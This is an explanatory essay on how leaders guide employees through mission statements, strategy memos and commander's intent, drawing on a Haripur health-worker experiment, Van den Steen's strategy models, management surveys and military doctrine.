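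At the start of the first session, a facilitator asked workers to write down what they thought the mission was, and read some of the answers aloud. The workers then watched the video and discussed what they had heard, why it mattered, what part they played in it, and how it compared with what they had written. Khan instructed the facilitators to ask questions instead of teaching, and to avoid any hint that they were monitoring performance. When workers complained about their conditions, the facilitators were to listen and admit that they could not fix the problems. The rest of the session was a refresher course in basic skills. There were three sessions a month apart, each lasting two to four hours, and in the later ones workers talked about how the mission had come up in their work.

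Another group of workers could earn a bonus of 25 rupees for each household they visited beyond their usual number, up to 500 rupees a month, or 2.9% of their salary. Another got both the mission sessions and the bonus. A placebo group had the skills refresher without any mention of the mission, and a control group carried on as before. Every month, interviewers asked ten random households in each worker's area whether the worker had visited the previous month and what she had done.

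The table shows the control group's results and, for every other group, the difference from the control group in percentage points.

| Group | Workers | Households visited in a month | Pregnant women checked, if visited | Households screened for tuberculosis, if visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 89 | 35.3% | 35.9% | 36.0% |
| Mission sessions | 267 | +5.7 | +6.0 | +5.0 |
| Bonus | 89 | +9.7 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
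| Mission sessions and bonus | 89 | +7.1 | +5.6 | +4.5 |
| Placebo training | 177 | +1.3 | −3.5 | +1.1 |

All the differences are statistically significant except those in the placebo row and for the bonus group's other duties.

The mission sessions raised visits by 5.7 points, or about nine more households a month for the average worker. Since the sessions included the skills refresher, the fairest measure of the mission's own effect is the comparison with the placebo group, which shows an increase of 4.4 points. The bonus raised visits more, which is unsurprising because it paid workers for visits.

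The other columns are more informative. Workers who received only the bonus visited more households but did no more in them. Workers who attended the mission sessions also checked more pregnant women and screened more households for tuberculosis, although tuberculosis is outside their core duties and the health officer never mentioned it. The figures for these duties are slightly less reliable than those for visits, because they cover only households that the workers visited, and the groups may have visited different kinds of household. But the pattern is consistent across tasks, and it also holds for workers who received both treatments.

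It may also explain why, in the column on visits, workers who had both the bonus and the mission sessions made fewer extra visits than those with the bonus alone, and so left money unclaimed. Workers reported that the mission sessions and the bonus each lengthened their working day, which was a little over five hours, by 15 to 17 minutes. Those who had attended the mission sessions spent roughly 12 of those minutes on visits to mothers and children. They also went to homes further from their own, an average of 18 minutes' walk away compared with 16 for the control group. The bonus workers did neither. A distant household earns the same bonus as a near one but takes longer to reach, while the mission's "no mother or child" includes distant households. Khan tested only one wording, so this link between the wording and the longer walks is a guess, but a concrete mission ought to have this sort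 of effect.

Households with children also reported less diarrhoea in all three treated groups, by 7 to 10 percentage points from a base of 29%. Khan treats this as suggestive because he did not design the survey to represent all children.

There is no way to tell how much of this came from the text and how much from the hours of talking about it, because nobody in the experiment only watched the video or only read the mission on a poster. A leader who wants Khan's results should assume that the talking is necessary. The sessions cost 349 rupees per worker. Khan estimates that they cost about 39 rupees for each extra visit, compared with about 74 for the bonus, which also requires someone to check the visits independently. These figures leave out the workers' time, six to twelve hours each.

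The visit figures cover only the three months of the programme, so they don't show how long the effect lasted. A year later, Khan's team telephoned the workers and asked whether they would list households with pregnant women or children, at various rates of pay. In the control group, 61% said they would do it for nothing. Workers who had attended the mission sessions were about 10 percentage points more likely to say so, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Oddly, only 47% of the control group accepted the same work for 50 rupees. Perhaps a small payment felt insulting, or perhaps people give a polite answer when a stranger asks for a favour. These answers are thin evidence that the motivation lasted.

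*Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover, and Performance* provides better evidence on fading, from a retail chain. The chief executive asked the managers of randomly selected stores to "do what they can" to reduce the number of employees who quit. The quit rate fell by between a fifth and a quarter. The effect faded after nine months and came back after a reminder. The request set a goal, not a mission, but the effect of a mission statement that is posted once and never mentioned again is unlikely to last longer. Three discussions followed by a reminder every six months or so would be a sensible starting point, though nobody seems to have tested that schedule.

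The health workers were also unusually promising subjects. Their department did not normally talk about its mission, and most of their households went unvisited in a given month, so they had a lot of room to improve. Their job also plainly helps people, and Khan leaves open how employees would respond in an organization without such a natural mission. A charity that opens every meeting with its mission, or a research group whose members already work long hours because they believe in the cause, probably has less to gain.

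### Who stays

The workers in Khan's study almost never leave their jobs, so any improvement had to come from the same people working differently. In most organizations, a message about purpose can also change who joins and who stays.

In *The Effects of a Short-Term Corporate Social Impact Activity on Employee Turnover*, Portocarrero and Burbano (2023) studied a large Latin American bank where randomly chosen new employees spent a day on a social-impact activity as part of their induction. Those who took part were less likely to have left almost a year later. Columbia Business School, where Burbano teaches, puts the reduction at 50%. That is a very large effect for one day, and a leader should probably expect less elsewhere. The effect also came from doing something for other people on paid time, not from reading about it.

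*Meaning at Work* (Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,976 people in which a company had employees reflect on their own purpose instead of presenting its mission to them. Performance improved, partly because some people left. Departures can raise average performance only if those who leave were performing below average. For example, if eight people in a team score 100 and two score 50, the average is 90. If those two leave, the average rises to 100 without anyone working harder.

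This may be good for everybody, since people who realize that a job doesn't suit them can find a better one. But it makes turnover hard to interpret as a measure of success. In the construction-supply experiment, we can't tell from the 13-point gap whether the company would have liked to keep the employees who left after reading about values. A leader who measures the effect of a mission by turnover alone should at least look at who left. Keeping people also has drawbacks. In the retail chain experiment, store managers spent more time on personnel matters and less on customer service, and sales did not change.

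### Effort and decisions

A mission can get people to put more effort into what they already know they should do, or it can change the choices they make. Leaders of growing organizations need both, but the effect on choices is what lets people who never speak to each other make compatible decisions.

The extra visits in Haripur are mostly a matter of effort. The workers had been in the job for 15 years on average and knew they were supposed to visit every household. Retraining them in the necessary skills made no difference, so ignorance was not holding them back. The longer walks and the tuberculosis checks are closer to decisions, because the mission sessions changed how workers divided their time. But each worker made those decisions alone, in an area that no other worker covered. If one had responded to the video by focusing on newborns and her neighbour by focusing on pregnant women,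 neither would have interfered with the other's work.

Khan gave some of the workers their mission sessions in groups of 20 to 30 and others privately with the facilitator. In a group, each worker could see that the others had heard the same message. That makes a large difference in the coordination games, where people hold back when they are unsure of each other, but it made no detectable difference in Haripur. Visits rose by 5.8 points in the group sessions and 5.4 in the private ones, a gap well within chance. A worker who believes in the mission has no reason to wait and see whether other workers believe in it too. So the best experiment on a mission statement shows that it can motivate people who work separately, but leaves open whether it can coordinate people who depend on each other.

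The toy experiment comes closer to that question, since its groups had to produce one design together, and a shared picture of the result seems to have helped them. But each group worked together on a single task, whereas people in a large organization have many tasks, and most of them will never discuss the picture with each other. Gartenberg and colleagues found that purpose correlates with profit only where employees also think that management has a clear direction. This is consistent with the idea that motivation and guidance are separate things and that a firm needs both, though a correlation can't establish it.

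The chief executive of the retail chain changed what his managers decided by naming one aim, and they made time for it by spending less time on customers. The bonus in Haripur similarly made one task count for more than the others. A mission is usually too broad to single out one task, which is also why the health workers improved at several duties at once instead of neglecting those that carried no bonus.

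Suppose one of those workers has an hour left in her day. She could check on a pregnant woman two doors away, whom she saw last week and is a little worried about, or walk to the edge of the village to see a family she hasn't visited in months. The health officer's mission gives her a reason to use the hour well, but it doesn't help her choose between the two visits. If he wants her and the other 709 workers to put families they haven't seen in months first, he will have to say so and explain why.

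## Writing a strategy memo that settles choices

The health officer in Haripur could settle his worker's choice between the two visits with one sentence about whom to see first. The head of a growing firm would need hundreds of such sentences, so a strategy memo settles a few choices, which are hard to select, and leaves the rest to its readers.

### Which choices belong in the memo

The Harvard economist Eric Van den Steen defines a strategy as "the smallest set of (core) choices to optimally guide the other choices" in *A Formal Theory of Strategy* (2013). In his model, several people work on one project, and each makes one decision. A decision can help the project by being right on its own terms, as when a team picks a fast database, and by fitting the other decisions, as when the database suits the customers that the sales staff are pursuing. Each person learns only about their own decision.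 One person, the strategist, can investigate a few decisions in advance, at a cost, and announce them. If nobody does this, each decision makes sense by itself, but the decisions don't fit together.

Suppose one team at the health software firm builds the record-keeping feature and another writes the training course for new customers. Each team has to design for either hospitals or small clinics, and each project costs $40,000. If both teams design for hospitals, each project earns $100,000. If both design for clinics, each earns $80,000. If the teams choose differently, neither project earns anything, because customers won't buy software that comes with the wrong training.

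Each lead studies the market alone and has a 60% chance of settling on hospitals. They both choose hospitals 36% of the time, both choose clinics 16% of the time, and choose differently 48% of the time. On average the two projects earn $97,600 and cost $80,000, for a profit of $17,600. If the founder announces hospitals and both teams follow, the profit is $120,000. If the founder announces clinics, the wrong choice, the profit is still $80,000. Van den Steen calls an announcement made without good information a "strategy bet" and shows that it can be worth making when having the projects fit together matters much more than being right.

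The teams may not follow, however. In the model, each person cares only about his or her own task, and follows the announcement only if

(value of fitting) × (chance of knowing what fits) × (chance that the announced choice will stand)

is greater than

(value of being right alone) × (chance of being right).

Suppose a strategy memo states which customer the founder has chosen, and a team has to pick a database. The team would gain 50 points from the database it likes best and is 90% sure which one that is, so following its own preference is worth 45 on average. It would gain 100 from the database that fits the founder's chosen customer and is 80% sure which one that is, so following the memo is worth 80. But if the team thinks there is an even chance that the founder will switch customers by spring, following the memo is worth only 40, and the team ignores it.

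Two of Van den Steen's criteria for including a choice in the strategy are that many other decisions depend strongly on it and that it is likely to last. In a volatile market, the choices that last may concern what the firm is good at, because its products will change. Start-ups should have shorter strategies, since fewer of their choices will last.

A choice that nothing else depends on doesn't belong in the memo, however important it is. Van den Steen's example is an airline's decision to hedge its fuel costs, which can determine whether the year is profitable but doesn't help anyone decide which passengers to pursue. For the same reason, a university department gains nothing from a joint research strategy unless its members' research agendas affect each other, for example through hiring, shared projects or the department's reputation. Similarly, the health workers in Haripur would gain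 from a rule about whom to visit first only if the health officer knows something they don't.

A strategy memo should settle the choices that guide other decisions. Many people would also include any decision that is hard to reverse, and the strategy scholar Pankaj Ghemawat argued in 1991 that such decisions are the ones to treat as strategic. Van den Steen agrees only in part. Irreversibility makes it more valuable to have a strategy first, because a bad fit can't be repaired afterwards, but the irreversible decision is often the one that needs guidance. Around 1985 the brewer Coors was considering a large brewery on the American East Coast, which made sense only if Coors meant to sell nationally. The brewery was the irreversible decision, but the memo should settle whether to sell nationally, because that answer also settles whether to build. An author can find such choices by starting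 with the decisions that would be most expensive to undo and asking what each one assumes.

Finally, a choice that everyone already expects gives no guidance, so "maximize shareholder value" is useless in a strategy. A decision not to do something attractive can be very informative.

In Van den Steen's example with 1,000 decisions, the strategist usually needs to announce only six or seven, or just one if everyone cares about the whole project. But the example assumes that every decision affects every other equally, that fitting with other decisions matters five times as much as being right on its own, and that people know for certain what fits. Decisions in real firms affect each other less evenly. The model also assumes that the strategist already knows how strongly the decisions affect each other, which the head of a fast-growing firm may have lost track of. Its proofs are therefore better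 for showing a memo's author what to look for than for setting the number of choices.

A small firm can often manage without a memo because the founders already think alike. Li and Van den Steen (2019) argue in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?* that culture, meaning shared beliefs and preferences, can substitute for strategy because it also guides decisions. They cite an earlier model by Li in which fast growth, especially through acquisitions, splits a culture, and the split can persist after growth stops. Founders may therefore first need a memo around the time they have stopped noticing that people disagree.

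### Who should write it

Strategy takes more than analysis, so buying a strategy from a consultant often goes badly. Van den Steen's *Strategy and the Strategist* (2013) explains why. When people disagree about the right course, they have to guess whether the firm will follow the announced strategy, and an outsider can't promise that it will. The outsider may then propose a strategy that he or she thinks is second best, because its choices are less controversial and people are more likely to carry it out.

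The same reasoning applies inside the firm. Even without bias, a head of marketing will tend to build a strategy around marketing. She is surer of her judgement there, and her promises about marketing decisions are believable because she controls them. Two people who agree about every decision can still write very different strategies, because each starts from the decisions they are surest of.

A chief executive can make a memo credible without controlling everything. In this model, the decisions that matter are both strategic and controversial. A strong conviction about one of these helps because readers expect the executive to stick to it, but a strong conviction about other people's smaller decisions can do harm, presumably because readers then expect the executive to interfere. If a consultant or chief of staff drafts the memo, the person who will have to defend its main choice should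 at least have argued over it and signed it.

### Turning a vague priority into a choice

*Turning Strategy Into Results* (2017), an MIT Sloan Management Review article by Donald Sull and several colleagues, quotes a large American company that listed "focus on our customers' needs and wants" among its priorities. No reader could guess the company or even its industry from that. The article suggests asking middle managers what they would stop doing because of a priority. If they can't name anything, the priority is too vague.

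The health software firm might start with the same sentence. It settles nothing, because no firm would choose the opposite. The founder could ask which customers it means and write "We build for hospitals." This is better, but it doesn't mention clinics, so the team that looks after them can still read it as permission to carry on. The next version states what the firm gives up: "We build for hospitals. Until the end of next year we will not add features that only small clinics want."

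A manager can now name something to stop, such as the appointment reminders that clinics have been asking for. The memo still needs the reason, which the founder might add while keeping the whole passage under fifty words: "Hospitals sign for five years and most clinics leave after one. If fewer than ten hospitals have signed by June, we will reconsider."

Firms avoid this step in several ways. Sull and his colleagues describe a retailer whose priority "focus on the fundamentals of the business" turned out to cover inventory, costs, speed, staff development and half a dozen other things. They also describe a European bank whose leaders agreed on four priorities, then added them to 173 existing items listed in the article, including nine values, 20 promises to stakeholders and 120 performance indicators. Employees ignored the new priorities and carried on as before.

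A firm can also cut its strategy too far. Sull's team spent four years helping groups of companies, eight to twelve a year, reduce their strategies to a target customer, an offer and a way of delivering it. This worked for a regional airline and a maker of steel girders, which each ran one stable business, but failed for an online job site that served job seekers, employers and advertisers at once. The team now recommends three to five priorities, each achievable in three to five years. That is close to Van den Steen's six or seven, but the numbers are unrelated, since Van den Steen's comes from a model and the team's mostly from experience with clients.

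### Amazon's written memos

A few sentences can tell the rest of a firm what was decided, but they leave little room for the argument behind the decision. Amazon's managers write that argument out in full, a practice that founder Jeff Bezos described in his 2017 letter to shareholders. Instead of using slides, they write prose memos of up to six pages, which everyone at the meeting reads in silence before discussing them. Bezos wrote that the memos vary a great deal in quality and that a good one can take a week or more, because the writers need to show it to colleagues, set it aside and then edit it again. Authors' names don't appear, since each memo comes from the whole team.

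The anonymity of these memos doesn't contradict Van den Steen's point about authorship. They mostly propose a decision to people in the room, who can question it, whereas a strategy memo goes to people who have to rely on it. The silent reading also makes the memo common knowledge among those present.

Whether the practice improves decisions is much less clear. Bezos thinks it does, and full sentences make it harder to hide a missing step in an argument than bullet points do. But nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison, and Amazon's success is weak evidence, since Amazon does many other things differently from its rivals.

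*How Do CEOs Make Strategy?* (Yang, Christensen and colleagues, 2020), the nearest systematic study, covers strategy-making more broadly. It draws on interviews with 262 chief executives of manufacturing firms, all Harvard Business School graduates, whose approaches to strategy were scored by how structured they were. The score included whether the executive could state the firm's goals, scope and advantage concisely, along with the use of evidence, the exploration of alternatives and regular communication with employees. Firms with more structured processes were larger and had grown faster. This may partly be because large firms need more structure, and the overall score can't isolate the effect of stating a strategy clearly, let alone in writing.

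### How many managers know the strategy

Surveys by Donald Sull and his colleagues are the usual evidence that firms communicate strategy badly. The most quoted figure comes from a 2015 *Harvard Business Review* article by Sull, Rebecca Homkes and Charles Sull, which reported that only 55% of middle managers could name even one of their company's top five priorities. Becker's Hospital Review's *5 misconceptions on strategy execution exposed* mistakenly says that 55% could not, when the correct figure is 45%.

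Other well-known figures differ because the researchers asked different people and counted different answers as correct.

| Report | Who answered | What counted as success | Share who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune and London Business School | 11,000 managers in over 400 companies | Naming the top three priorities | About a third |
| *Turning Strategy Into Results* | Top executives | Naming three of the five priorities that the top team itself listed most often | Barely half in the typical company |
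| *No One Knows Your Strategy* | Executives and middle managers in 124 organizations | Naming three priorities in up to five tries | 28% |

The first row is the survey behind Fortune's *Your Boss Probably Has No Clue What Your Company’s Top Priorities Are* (2015). London Business School's *Why senior managers can't name their firms' top priorities* says the respondents included people taking the school's own course on carrying out strategy, some of whom may have enrolled because their firms were struggling to do so. The *Harvard Business Review* article drew on 7,600 managers in 262 companies, and according to CFA Institute's *Why Strategy Execution Unravels* (2015), the researchers deliberately chose complex companies in volatile industries. A firm with one product in a stable market would probably do better. The studies share some researchers and much of their questionnaire, so they don't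 independently confirm each other.

The second row measures agreement more than knowledge. If every member of a top team made the same mistake about the official priorities, the team would get a perfect score.

The most useful result comes from a single firm. MIT Sloan Management Review's *No One Knows Your Strategy* (2018) describes an American technology company with more than 10,000 employees, whose chief executive had kept the same five priorities for two years and talked about them regularly. In the company's own survey, 97% of senior leaders said they clearly understood the priorities. The researchers then asked the 132 leaders whom the company considered most important for the strategy to list them. Only a quarter could list three, and a third could not list any. Of the 11 people in the top team, three could name one and two could name none. Asking people to list the priorities is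 therefore a better test than asking whether they understand them. However, a manager may recite all five and still choose wrongly, which only an unforeseen case would reveal.

Across the organizations in the 2018 article, the ability to list the company's priorities dropped most sharply just below the top team. In the typical company, 51% of the top team could list them, compared with 22% of their direct reports. Managers were more likely to be aligned with the strategy if their bosses consistently explained why the team's goals mattered to the team and to the whole company, which was the best predictor among 69 survey questions. This is a correlation, and managers who already know the strategy may find their bosses' explanations easier to follow, but it is a good reason to brief the second level in person before sending the memo to everyone.

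Teams that know the priorities may still fail to work together. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2015), summarizing the *Harvard Business Review* article, reports that 84% of managers could rely on their boss and their direct reports, but only 9% could consistently rely on colleagues in other units. Most of these firms already made good use of tools for passing goals down the hierarchy. So a memo should also state which teams are counting on which others, and for what.

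### Whether agreement improves performance

Researchers call agreement among top managers about the firm's goals and strategy "strategic consensus". Some studies found that firms with more consensus performed better, several found no relation, and one from 1985 found that firms with more consensus performed worse. *To agree or not to agree?* (Kellermanns, Walter and colleagues, 2011) combined the earlier studies and found a positive effect overall, whose strength depended on other conditions.

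That supports writing the memo, though not very strongly. Success may produce agreement, since managers have less to argue about in a good year. Agreeing on a bad strategy also helps only if fit matters so much that any shared choice is better than none, as in the example of the two teams.

Leaders shouldn't try to get consensus by discouraging argument. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* argues that dissent is not the opposite of consensus, and that consensus is supposed to help mainly after a decision, when people have to carry it out. A team can argue hard about hospitals and clinics for a month and then all work from the same answer. If they skip the argument, they may agree only on the memo's wording.

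### Deliberate ambiguity

Sometimes a leader wants people to agree only on the wording. Eric Eisenberg, a communication scholar, made the classic case for this in *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984). He argued that clarity is only one of several things a speaker may reasonably want. People with different views can unite behind an abstract statement while each group interprets it in its own way, which he called "unified diversity". An organization can also change direction more easily if its principles can be reinterpreted. Vague wording also preserves working relationships and lets a speaker deny an unwelcome interpretation later. Eisenberg recognized that this deniability can protect people who already have power.

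His argument is strongest where people's choices hardly affect each other. Members of Van den Steen's university department lose nothing if each defines "excellent research" differently, and a precise definition might drive out good colleagues. The argument also suits a mission statement, which must last through several changes of strategy.

It is much weaker when readers must choose between projects that depend on each other. If the founder of the software firm writes "We serve health care providers with outstanding tools", the record-keeping team can take "providers" to mean hospitals and the training team can take it to mean clinics. The expected profit then falls back to $17,600. Both leads will say they support the strategy, and they will discover the difference only after each has spent $40,000. By avoiding an argument in January, the founder may face a worse one in September, with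 less money.

Much vagueness is probably not deliberate in Eisenberg's sense. Homkes attributes part of the confusion in her surveys to unwillingness to make hard choices. Sull and his colleagues describe leadership teams that settle on abstractions because these won't limit anyone's options.

Leaving a matter out of the memo is usually better than writing about it vaguely. If the founder names hospitals as the customer and doesn't mention databases, the database team can see that it can choose the database itself. A vague sentence about databases would leave the team wondering whether someone has already decided.

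Sometimes the founder really hasn't decided, perhaps because a large hospital group is due to answer in March. The founder can then write in the memo that the choice between hospitals and clinics is open until the end of March, and that until then no team should start work that would be useful for only one of them. Meanwhile, the record-keeping team can make the software faster, which both kinds of customer want.

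## Writing a commander's intent and deciding how much freedom it leaves

The founder can leave the choice between hospitals and clinics open until the end of March because nobody has to make it sooner, but soldiers often have to choose at once. An officer who finds a bridge gone may have a few minutes to pick another route and no working radio. The commander's intent should help with that choice. The commander has to decide what to put in the statement and how far subordinates may depart from the plan.

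### From Prussian orders to American doctrine

After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, its reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Over the following decades the army learned to give a subordinate commander a clear goal, resources and a deadline, and to let him choose the method. It wrote this approach, known in German as *Auftragstaktik* (roughly "mission tactics"), into its regulations in 1888. According to the U.S. Army's *ADRP 6-0* (2012), an earlier manual on command, officers had a duty, not just permission, to do whatever the situation required as they saw it.

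American officers took a serious interest after William Sherman, the recipient of Grant's letter, visited Europe in 1871 and 1872. Shattuck dates the entry of commander's intent into American doctrine to 1982, but Patterson's *Commander's Intent: Its Evolution in the United States Army* (1995) traces it to the Army's first Field Service Regulations, published in 1905.

Subordinates learned much less from that early version than they do from today's. Eben Swift, the officer who did most to import the idea, expected a general to explain his intentions in a letter of instruction but leave them out of the order that controlled troops in battle. In 1906 he wrote that only the staff needed to know a commander's future intentions. German commanders also held information back, partly for secrecy and partly because knowing too much might distract subordinates when the plan changed.

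The idea faded from doctrine in the 1960s. Most fights in Vietnam involved only one or two companies, and helicopters let battalion, brigade and division commanders fly overhead and tell the company commander what to do. Soldiers called such a commander the "Big Squad Leader in the Sky". Patterson admits he has no direct evidence, but his explanation is that Swift wanted commanders to state their intentions because they couldn't be everywhere, and in a helicopter they nearly could be. A founder who can read every team's chat channel faces a similar temptation to direct the work.

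*FM 100-5*, the Army's main operations manual, brought the idea back. The 1982 edition, which many officers remember as the beginning, mentions commander's intent in only one passage. The final draft, which Huba Wass de Czege wrote working from the German doctrine of the time, had a fuller definition, and the 1986 edition printed almost the same one. The 1993 edition called for a concise statement of the purpose and end state, which soldiers two levels down must understand, and said it should not summarize the plan.

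*Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles* (Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern, 2026) says that the term "mission command" entered Army doctrine in 2003. In 2012 the Army used it to replace "command and control", and the term soon meant a philosophy, a staff function and a system all at once. *ADP 6-0*, the 2019 manual, therefore restored "command and control" for the general activity and kept "mission command" for the approach that leaves decisions to subordinates. The manual still seems to be in force, and Berntsen and colleagues treat it as current in October 2026. A newer doctrine note, described in DVIDS's *ADN 1-26 Evolving the Command Post to Employ C2 Nodes* (2026), instead covers replacing large headquarters with networks of small ones.

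### What the statement contains

More than a decade after 1982, officers still disagreed about what belonged in an intent statement. Shattuck collected opinions from officers studying at two Army schools. One thought the statement should have five elements, while another thought it should have two.

*ADP 6-0* lets commanders choose the format of their intent, which may include a purpose, key tasks and an end state. The purpose explains why the operation matters to the larger force, which is broader than the reason for one unit's task. Key tasks are what the force as a whole must do, such as controlling a piece of ground, and the commander should give the reason for each. The end state can cover the commander's own force, the enemy, the ground and the civilians.

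An order also contains a mission and a plan, and writers easily confuse them with the intent. The mission gives a unit its task. Officers often call this sentence a mission statement, but it has little in common with a company's or charity's mission statement. The plan describes how the units will carry out their tasks together. Suppose the health software firm is installing its records in its first hospital over a weekend. The founder's order might contain these three passages.

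| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Who does what, when, where and why | The installation team will move all twelve wards to the new records by 6 a.m. on Monday so that the hospital can switch off its old system. |
| Plan | How people divide and order the work | Move two wards at a time, starting with surgery. Load the medicine lists first and the appointments on Sunday night. |
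| Intent | The wider purpose and the end state | Three other hospitals will judge us by this weekend. On Monday morning every nurse must be able to see which medicines each patient is due. Everything else can wait. |

On Sunday night a technician finds that loading the appointments makes the medicine lists take several minutes to open. She would keep loading them if she followed the plan or the mission, which requires the team to move everything. Under the intent, she should stop, and she can do so without waking anyone.

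The rule that people two levels down must understand the intent also helps when their direct boss's instructions become outdated. Suppose the founder's head of installation told the technician to finish the appointments whatever happened, and is now asleep. If she knows only what her boss wants, she should finish them, but if she also knows what the founder wants, she can see that the instruction no longer serves its purpose. The rule also requires the writer to make the statement clear to people who did not attend the planning meetings. In the Army, each commander's intent must also fit the intent of the commanders one and two levels above.

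*ADP 6-0* tells commanders to write the statement themselves and, if possible, to deliver it in person so that people can ask questions. Field Marshal William Slim, who led the British army that retook Burma in the Second World War, let people who wrote better than he did draft his operation orders, but he always wrote the paragraph on his intention himself. Modern commanders don't always do this. Shafley, in *Put the Commander back in Commander's Intent*, describes leading a squadron of American destroyers through a series of exercises. His staff wrote the orders in the standard format, with purpose, method and acceptable risk, and refined the format after each exercise. After each order, he still had to explain to the other commanders in plain language what he wanted. He concluded that the order is for planners and the people on watch, while the intent is for commanders.

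### How an intent turns into a plan

The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 intent statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words. Most had between 76 and 200. These counts don't show which statements worked, but a 484-word statement takes about three minutes to read aloud, and hardly anyone two levels down will remember it the next night.

Shattuck reprints an intent statement of about 235 words that a brigade commander wrote during a mock battle at the Army's National Training Center in California. The commander took pride in writing clear statements that followed doctrine. The first sentence gives the purpose, which is to protect the corps (the larger force the brigade belongs to) while more troops build up behind it. The last sentence gives the end state, in which the enemy's lead battalion is destroyed and the brigade controls two mountain passes and is ready to fight the regiments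 that follow.

Between the two are a sentence on the brigade's own task and then about 135 words of instructions to individual units. A light infantry unit will infiltrate to secure a particular hill and block the corridor beside it. An armoured task force will pin down the main body of the enemy's advance guard and attack it from the side. Artillery, aircraft and mines will push the enemy into the southern approach, where the task force will be waiting.

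All of this is useful, and the artillery needs it, but it belongs in the plan. Putting it in the intent changes what counts as failure. Suppose the light infantry finds a strong enemy force on the hill. The statement makes taking the hill part of the intent, so the infantry can't satisfy the intent without attacking. A sharp officer would see from the statement that the hill matters because of the corridor and would look for another place to block it, but he would have to decide for himself which parts of his commander's intent to ignore.

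A shorter statement could read: "We are protecting the corps while its reinforcements arrive behind us. When we finish, we must have destroyed the enemy's lead battalion and hold both passes, ready to fight the regiments that follow. If we can't do both, hold the passes." This version has 41 words and leaves the infantry free to block the corridor from wherever the enemy is weakest. The last sentence is new because the original doesn't rank its aims, which only the commander can do. The original's long description of the method may have hidden this gap, since nobody has to choose between aims in a plan where everything succeeds.

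At a later briefing during the same exercise, one of the battalion commanders asked what exactly his unit was supposed to do. The brigade commander, a little frustrated, told him to take care of his task, because otherwise another task force "will not be able to get through". Shattuck thinks this was arguably a much clearer statement of intent than the written one. From it, the battalion commander learned his priority and who depended on it. If the enemy had blocked his route, he could have looked for another way to get the other force through.

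The spoken version has weaknesses too. It gives no end state, so the battalion wouldn't know what to do once the other force was through. It also worked partly because both men were in the same briefing and knew what "this" meant. Somebody who wasn't there, such as a company commander in that battalion, would have needed a written sentence or two.

Dotterer, in *Commander's Intent: Less is Better*, suggests that a commander find those sentences by completing "If we do nothing else during tomorrow's mission, we must". He reports that observers at an Army training centre heard many company commanders give long intent statements, either because they had copied in everything from the battalion's and brigade's statements or because their companies had conflicting missions. A commander with conflicting missions should ask his superior which one matters most. That can be an awkward question, but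 the superior should have to answer it, since he assigned the missions.

The exercise is equally useful in a company, but it produces only a priority, and the writer still has to add the purpose. The founder's answer might be "show every nurse the medicine lists on Monday morning". If the founder also wants to include "move all the appointments" and "keep within the overtime budget", the exercise forces the founder to decide which of the three can slip.

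A short sentence can fail this test as well. Irion and Callison's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* praises FedEx founder Fred Smith for telling his employees to deliver every package undamaged, on time and "in a cost-effective manner". That is a sound standard for a normal day. But when a van breaks down an hour before a deadline, the driver has to know whether to pay for a taxi, and the aims of being on time and being cost-effective give opposite answers. Most drivers could probably guess that speed comes first, because customers have paid for it, but the guidance doesn't rank the aims.

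### Freedom and synchronization

An intent gives people freedom by describing results they could achieve in several ways. In his foreword to Finney and Klug's *Mission Command in the 21st Century* (2016), General Robert Brown pictures the intent as a box. One point inside it is the solution the commander would have chosen, and another, nearer the edge, is the one a subordinate is likely to choose. Brown calls the gap between them risk, which the commander accepts. When a subordinate's solution falls outside the box, the commander has to coach him until he finds one inside.

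Moshe Dayan, who led Israel's army in its 1956 campaign against Egypt in the Sinai desert, gave his commanders a great deal of freedom. He could show a unit's commander the Suez Canal on a map, name the route and tell him to be there in 48 hours. The commander was not to ask for more men, weapons or vehicles, because there were none, but he had to keep reporting his advances. After giving such orders, Dayan could do little to influence the battle. At one point a brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. Dayan later wrote that with so much improvisation, and without strong control, the army's "capacity for misadventure" was limitless.

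Israel still took most of the Sinai in about a week, so his orders can't have been entirely wrong. They let each brigade move as fast as it could, and nobody knows how much a more careful plan would have slowed the advance. The brigade commander in California made the opposite choice, so each of his units would have known exactly where the others were supposed to be. But if the enemy had surprised them, they would have had to abandon parts of his stated intent to respond.

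A little mathematics shows how to choose between the two. In 2006 the economists Wouter Dessein and Tano Santos published a model of how far an organization should let its members adapt to what they learn locally when their work also has to fit together. A much smaller model in the same spirit has two units that plan to attack at the same hour and then lose contact with each other. Each learns something about the ground in front of it. The best time for the first unit turns out to be θ1 hours after the planned time, and the best time for the second is θ2 hours after it, with negative numbers meaning earlier. The two numbers are unrelated. Each averages zero and has a variance, or average squared size, of σ². If the units attack a1 and a2 hours after the planned time, the force loses

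(a1 − θ1)² + (a2 − θ2)² + β(a1 − a2)²

The first two terms are the units' losses from attacking at the wrong time for their ground, and the third is their loss from attacking at different times. The number β measures how much it matters that they attack together.

If both keep to the plan, a1 and a2 are zero and the average loss is 2σ². If each follows only its own evidence, the first two terms disappear, but the units drift apart and lose 2βσ² on average. They can also go part of the way. If each acts on a fraction k of its evidence, so that a unit with θ = 4 and k = ½ attacks two hours late, the average loss is

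2σ² × [(1 − k)² + βk²]

which is smallest when k = 1/(1 + β). The loss is then 2βσ²/(1 + β).

The table gives losses as multiples of σ². Its last column shows the loss, 2βσ²/(1 + 2β), if the units could share their evidence and choose their times together.

| Importance of acting together (β) | Keep to the plan | Follow own evidence | Best fraction of own evidence | Loss at that fraction | Loss if the units can talk |
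|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 2 | 0.5 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 25% | 1.5 | 0.86 |

When β is 1, a rigid plan and complete freedom are equally bad, and a halfway response halves the loss. When β is 3, complete freedom is three times as bad as the rigid plan, and the best partial response reduces the plan's loss by only a quarter. A commander whose units depend on each other this much should spend more time on the plan and allow only small departures from it. When β is only ¼, letting units do what they think best provides nearly all the benefit.

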